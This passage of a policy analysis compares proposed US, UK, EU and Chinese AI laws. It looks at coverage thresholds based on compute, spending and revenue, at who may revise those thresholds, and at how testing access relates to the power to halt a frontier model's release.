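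Spending rises earlier than revenue, because a developer pays for chips and engineers before it has anything to sell. It is also a better guide to what a company might build. But the FRONTIER Act requires a company to pass both tests before it moves up a tier. Revenue alone could move a large retailer with one experimental model into the top tier, and spending alone could impose the full duties on a start-up with no sales. However, a company that can spend $10 billion on AI can afford an assessor, whether the money comes from customers or investors, so Congress could drop the revenue test for the top tier without harming small firms.

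The bill's definition of AI spending also includes security and evaluation, so a company just below $10 billion could move into the top tier by hiring more safety testers. The effect would usually be small, but leaving these costs out would remove a penalty on work the bill is meant to encourage.

A threshold based on training cost has some of the weaknesses of both compute and spending thresholds. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, sets its threshold at $100 million in computing costs. Model B's training run took about 42 million chip-hours, which would cost $83 million at $2 an hour, below the threshold, or $104 million at $2.50, above it. The bill's separate $500 million revenue test would exclude Model B at either price.

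### Who can change the numbers

When a statute sets a numerical threshold, developers can tell whether the law covers them, and a minister can't move the threshold to help a friendly company or punish a hostile one. But the number goes out of date. The Tony Blair Institute's paper recommended leaving most technical details, including thresholds, to expert and well-funded authorities, because models and the methods for testing them change quickly.

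The American AI Security Act delegates the most. According to MeriTalk, it leaves its scope largely to Commerce Department regulations. Officials could include Model B, but an administration that opposed the law could weaken it by defining the scope narrowly or taking years to define it.

Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A joint resolution normally also needs the president's signature, so lowering the threshold to cover Model B would be almost as hard as passing a new law.

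The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds on their own, but not lower them. The Under Secretary of Commerce would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase was warranted. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final regulation.

This limit makes the bill's own criteria hard to meet. Officials must aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances can make a smaller model as dangerous as an older, larger one. At Epoch AI's estimated rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations at one review would take about 1.25 × 10^25 at the next. The Under Secretary could find that models like B had become a serious danger and still have no authority to cover them.

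Raising the threshold makes sense if the law is meant to cover only the few most advanced models. As chips become cheaper, more companies will train models above 10^26 operations, and many of those models will be well behind the leaders. Letting officials only raise the threshold also reassures small developers that the law won't gradually be extended to them. But a model does not become safer because a rival builds a better one. If the aim is to prevent catastrophes, the threshold should be based on the abilities that could cause them, which may mean lowering it. The bill leaves unclear whether officials could restore the old threshold after raising it.

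The EU's approach is better on this point because its law sets a number that the Commission can raise or lower. Congress could allow similar changes within fixed limits, for example between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, and require published reasons and a notice period. Developers would know the range in advance, and officials could respond to Model B without waiting for Congress to pass another act.

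### Expertise, testing and the power to stop

A law can apply to Model A but give the best testers no right to examine it, or let them examine it but leave only another body able to act on any danger they find. In Britain, funding has also separated expertise from legal power. The Tony Blair Institute noted in 2024 that the government had allocated £400 million to AISI until the end of the decade and £10 million to help existing regulators develop their AI skills. AISI could hire experts, but only the regulators, which had few experts, had legal powers.

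In the United States, the two federal testing bills would give the right of access to the NSA and the Energy Department. These agencies have more of the necessary secret knowledge than CAISI but less practice at getting a frontier model to show its full abilities. An inexperienced team might conclude that Model A can't do something when it only needed better tools. The Great American AI Act draft would instead have given CAISI more money to evaluate models and develop standards, but FedScoop describes those standards as voluntary.

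The FRONTIER Act would move most of the testing outside government. Licensed IVOs could hire specialists faster than a public agency and pay them more, and several IVOs could work at once. But officials would learn about Model A mainly from reports and supporting records. If they had to defend an emergency order in court, a private organisation chosen by the developer would hold much of the knowledge behind it.

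Separating the tester from the person who can stop a release frees testers to report uncertain findings and gives a second group of people the chance to catch a mistaken result before it costs a company millions. But it also causes delay, and sometimes nobody acts at all. If an IVO concludes on 1 March that Model A poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Commerce Secretary by 4 March, but the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to decide what to do.

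The Secretary could issue a provisional order quickly. A final order would also require a technical assessment if the department had published methods for judging that kind of risk. If its staff had never examined Model A, they would have to rely on the IVO's work or learn about the model during the emergency. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring a written decision within a few days of a referral and giving CAISI access to the model at the same time.

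Some proposals would let officials stop a model without giving them the right to test it. The AI Kill Switch Act and the British "kill switch" amendments take this approach, and the June export controls worked in much the same way. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, also wants the government to have some power to halt the deployment of models with catastrophic risks. A power that does not depend on testing lets officials act at once on intelligence about an attack. But it also makes mistakes more likely, and a company may find it hard to disprove a danger that nobody has measured.

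The EU avoids most of these gaps because the Commission can act on its own AI Office's tests without persuading another agency. But the same institution would investigate Model B's company, judge its own test and choose the remedy. The EU courts provide an outside check, though probably a slow one for a company with one product and $40 million in revenue.

China's internet regulator also controls the tests and the launch, but it could approve Model B because the tests do not cover hacking skills.
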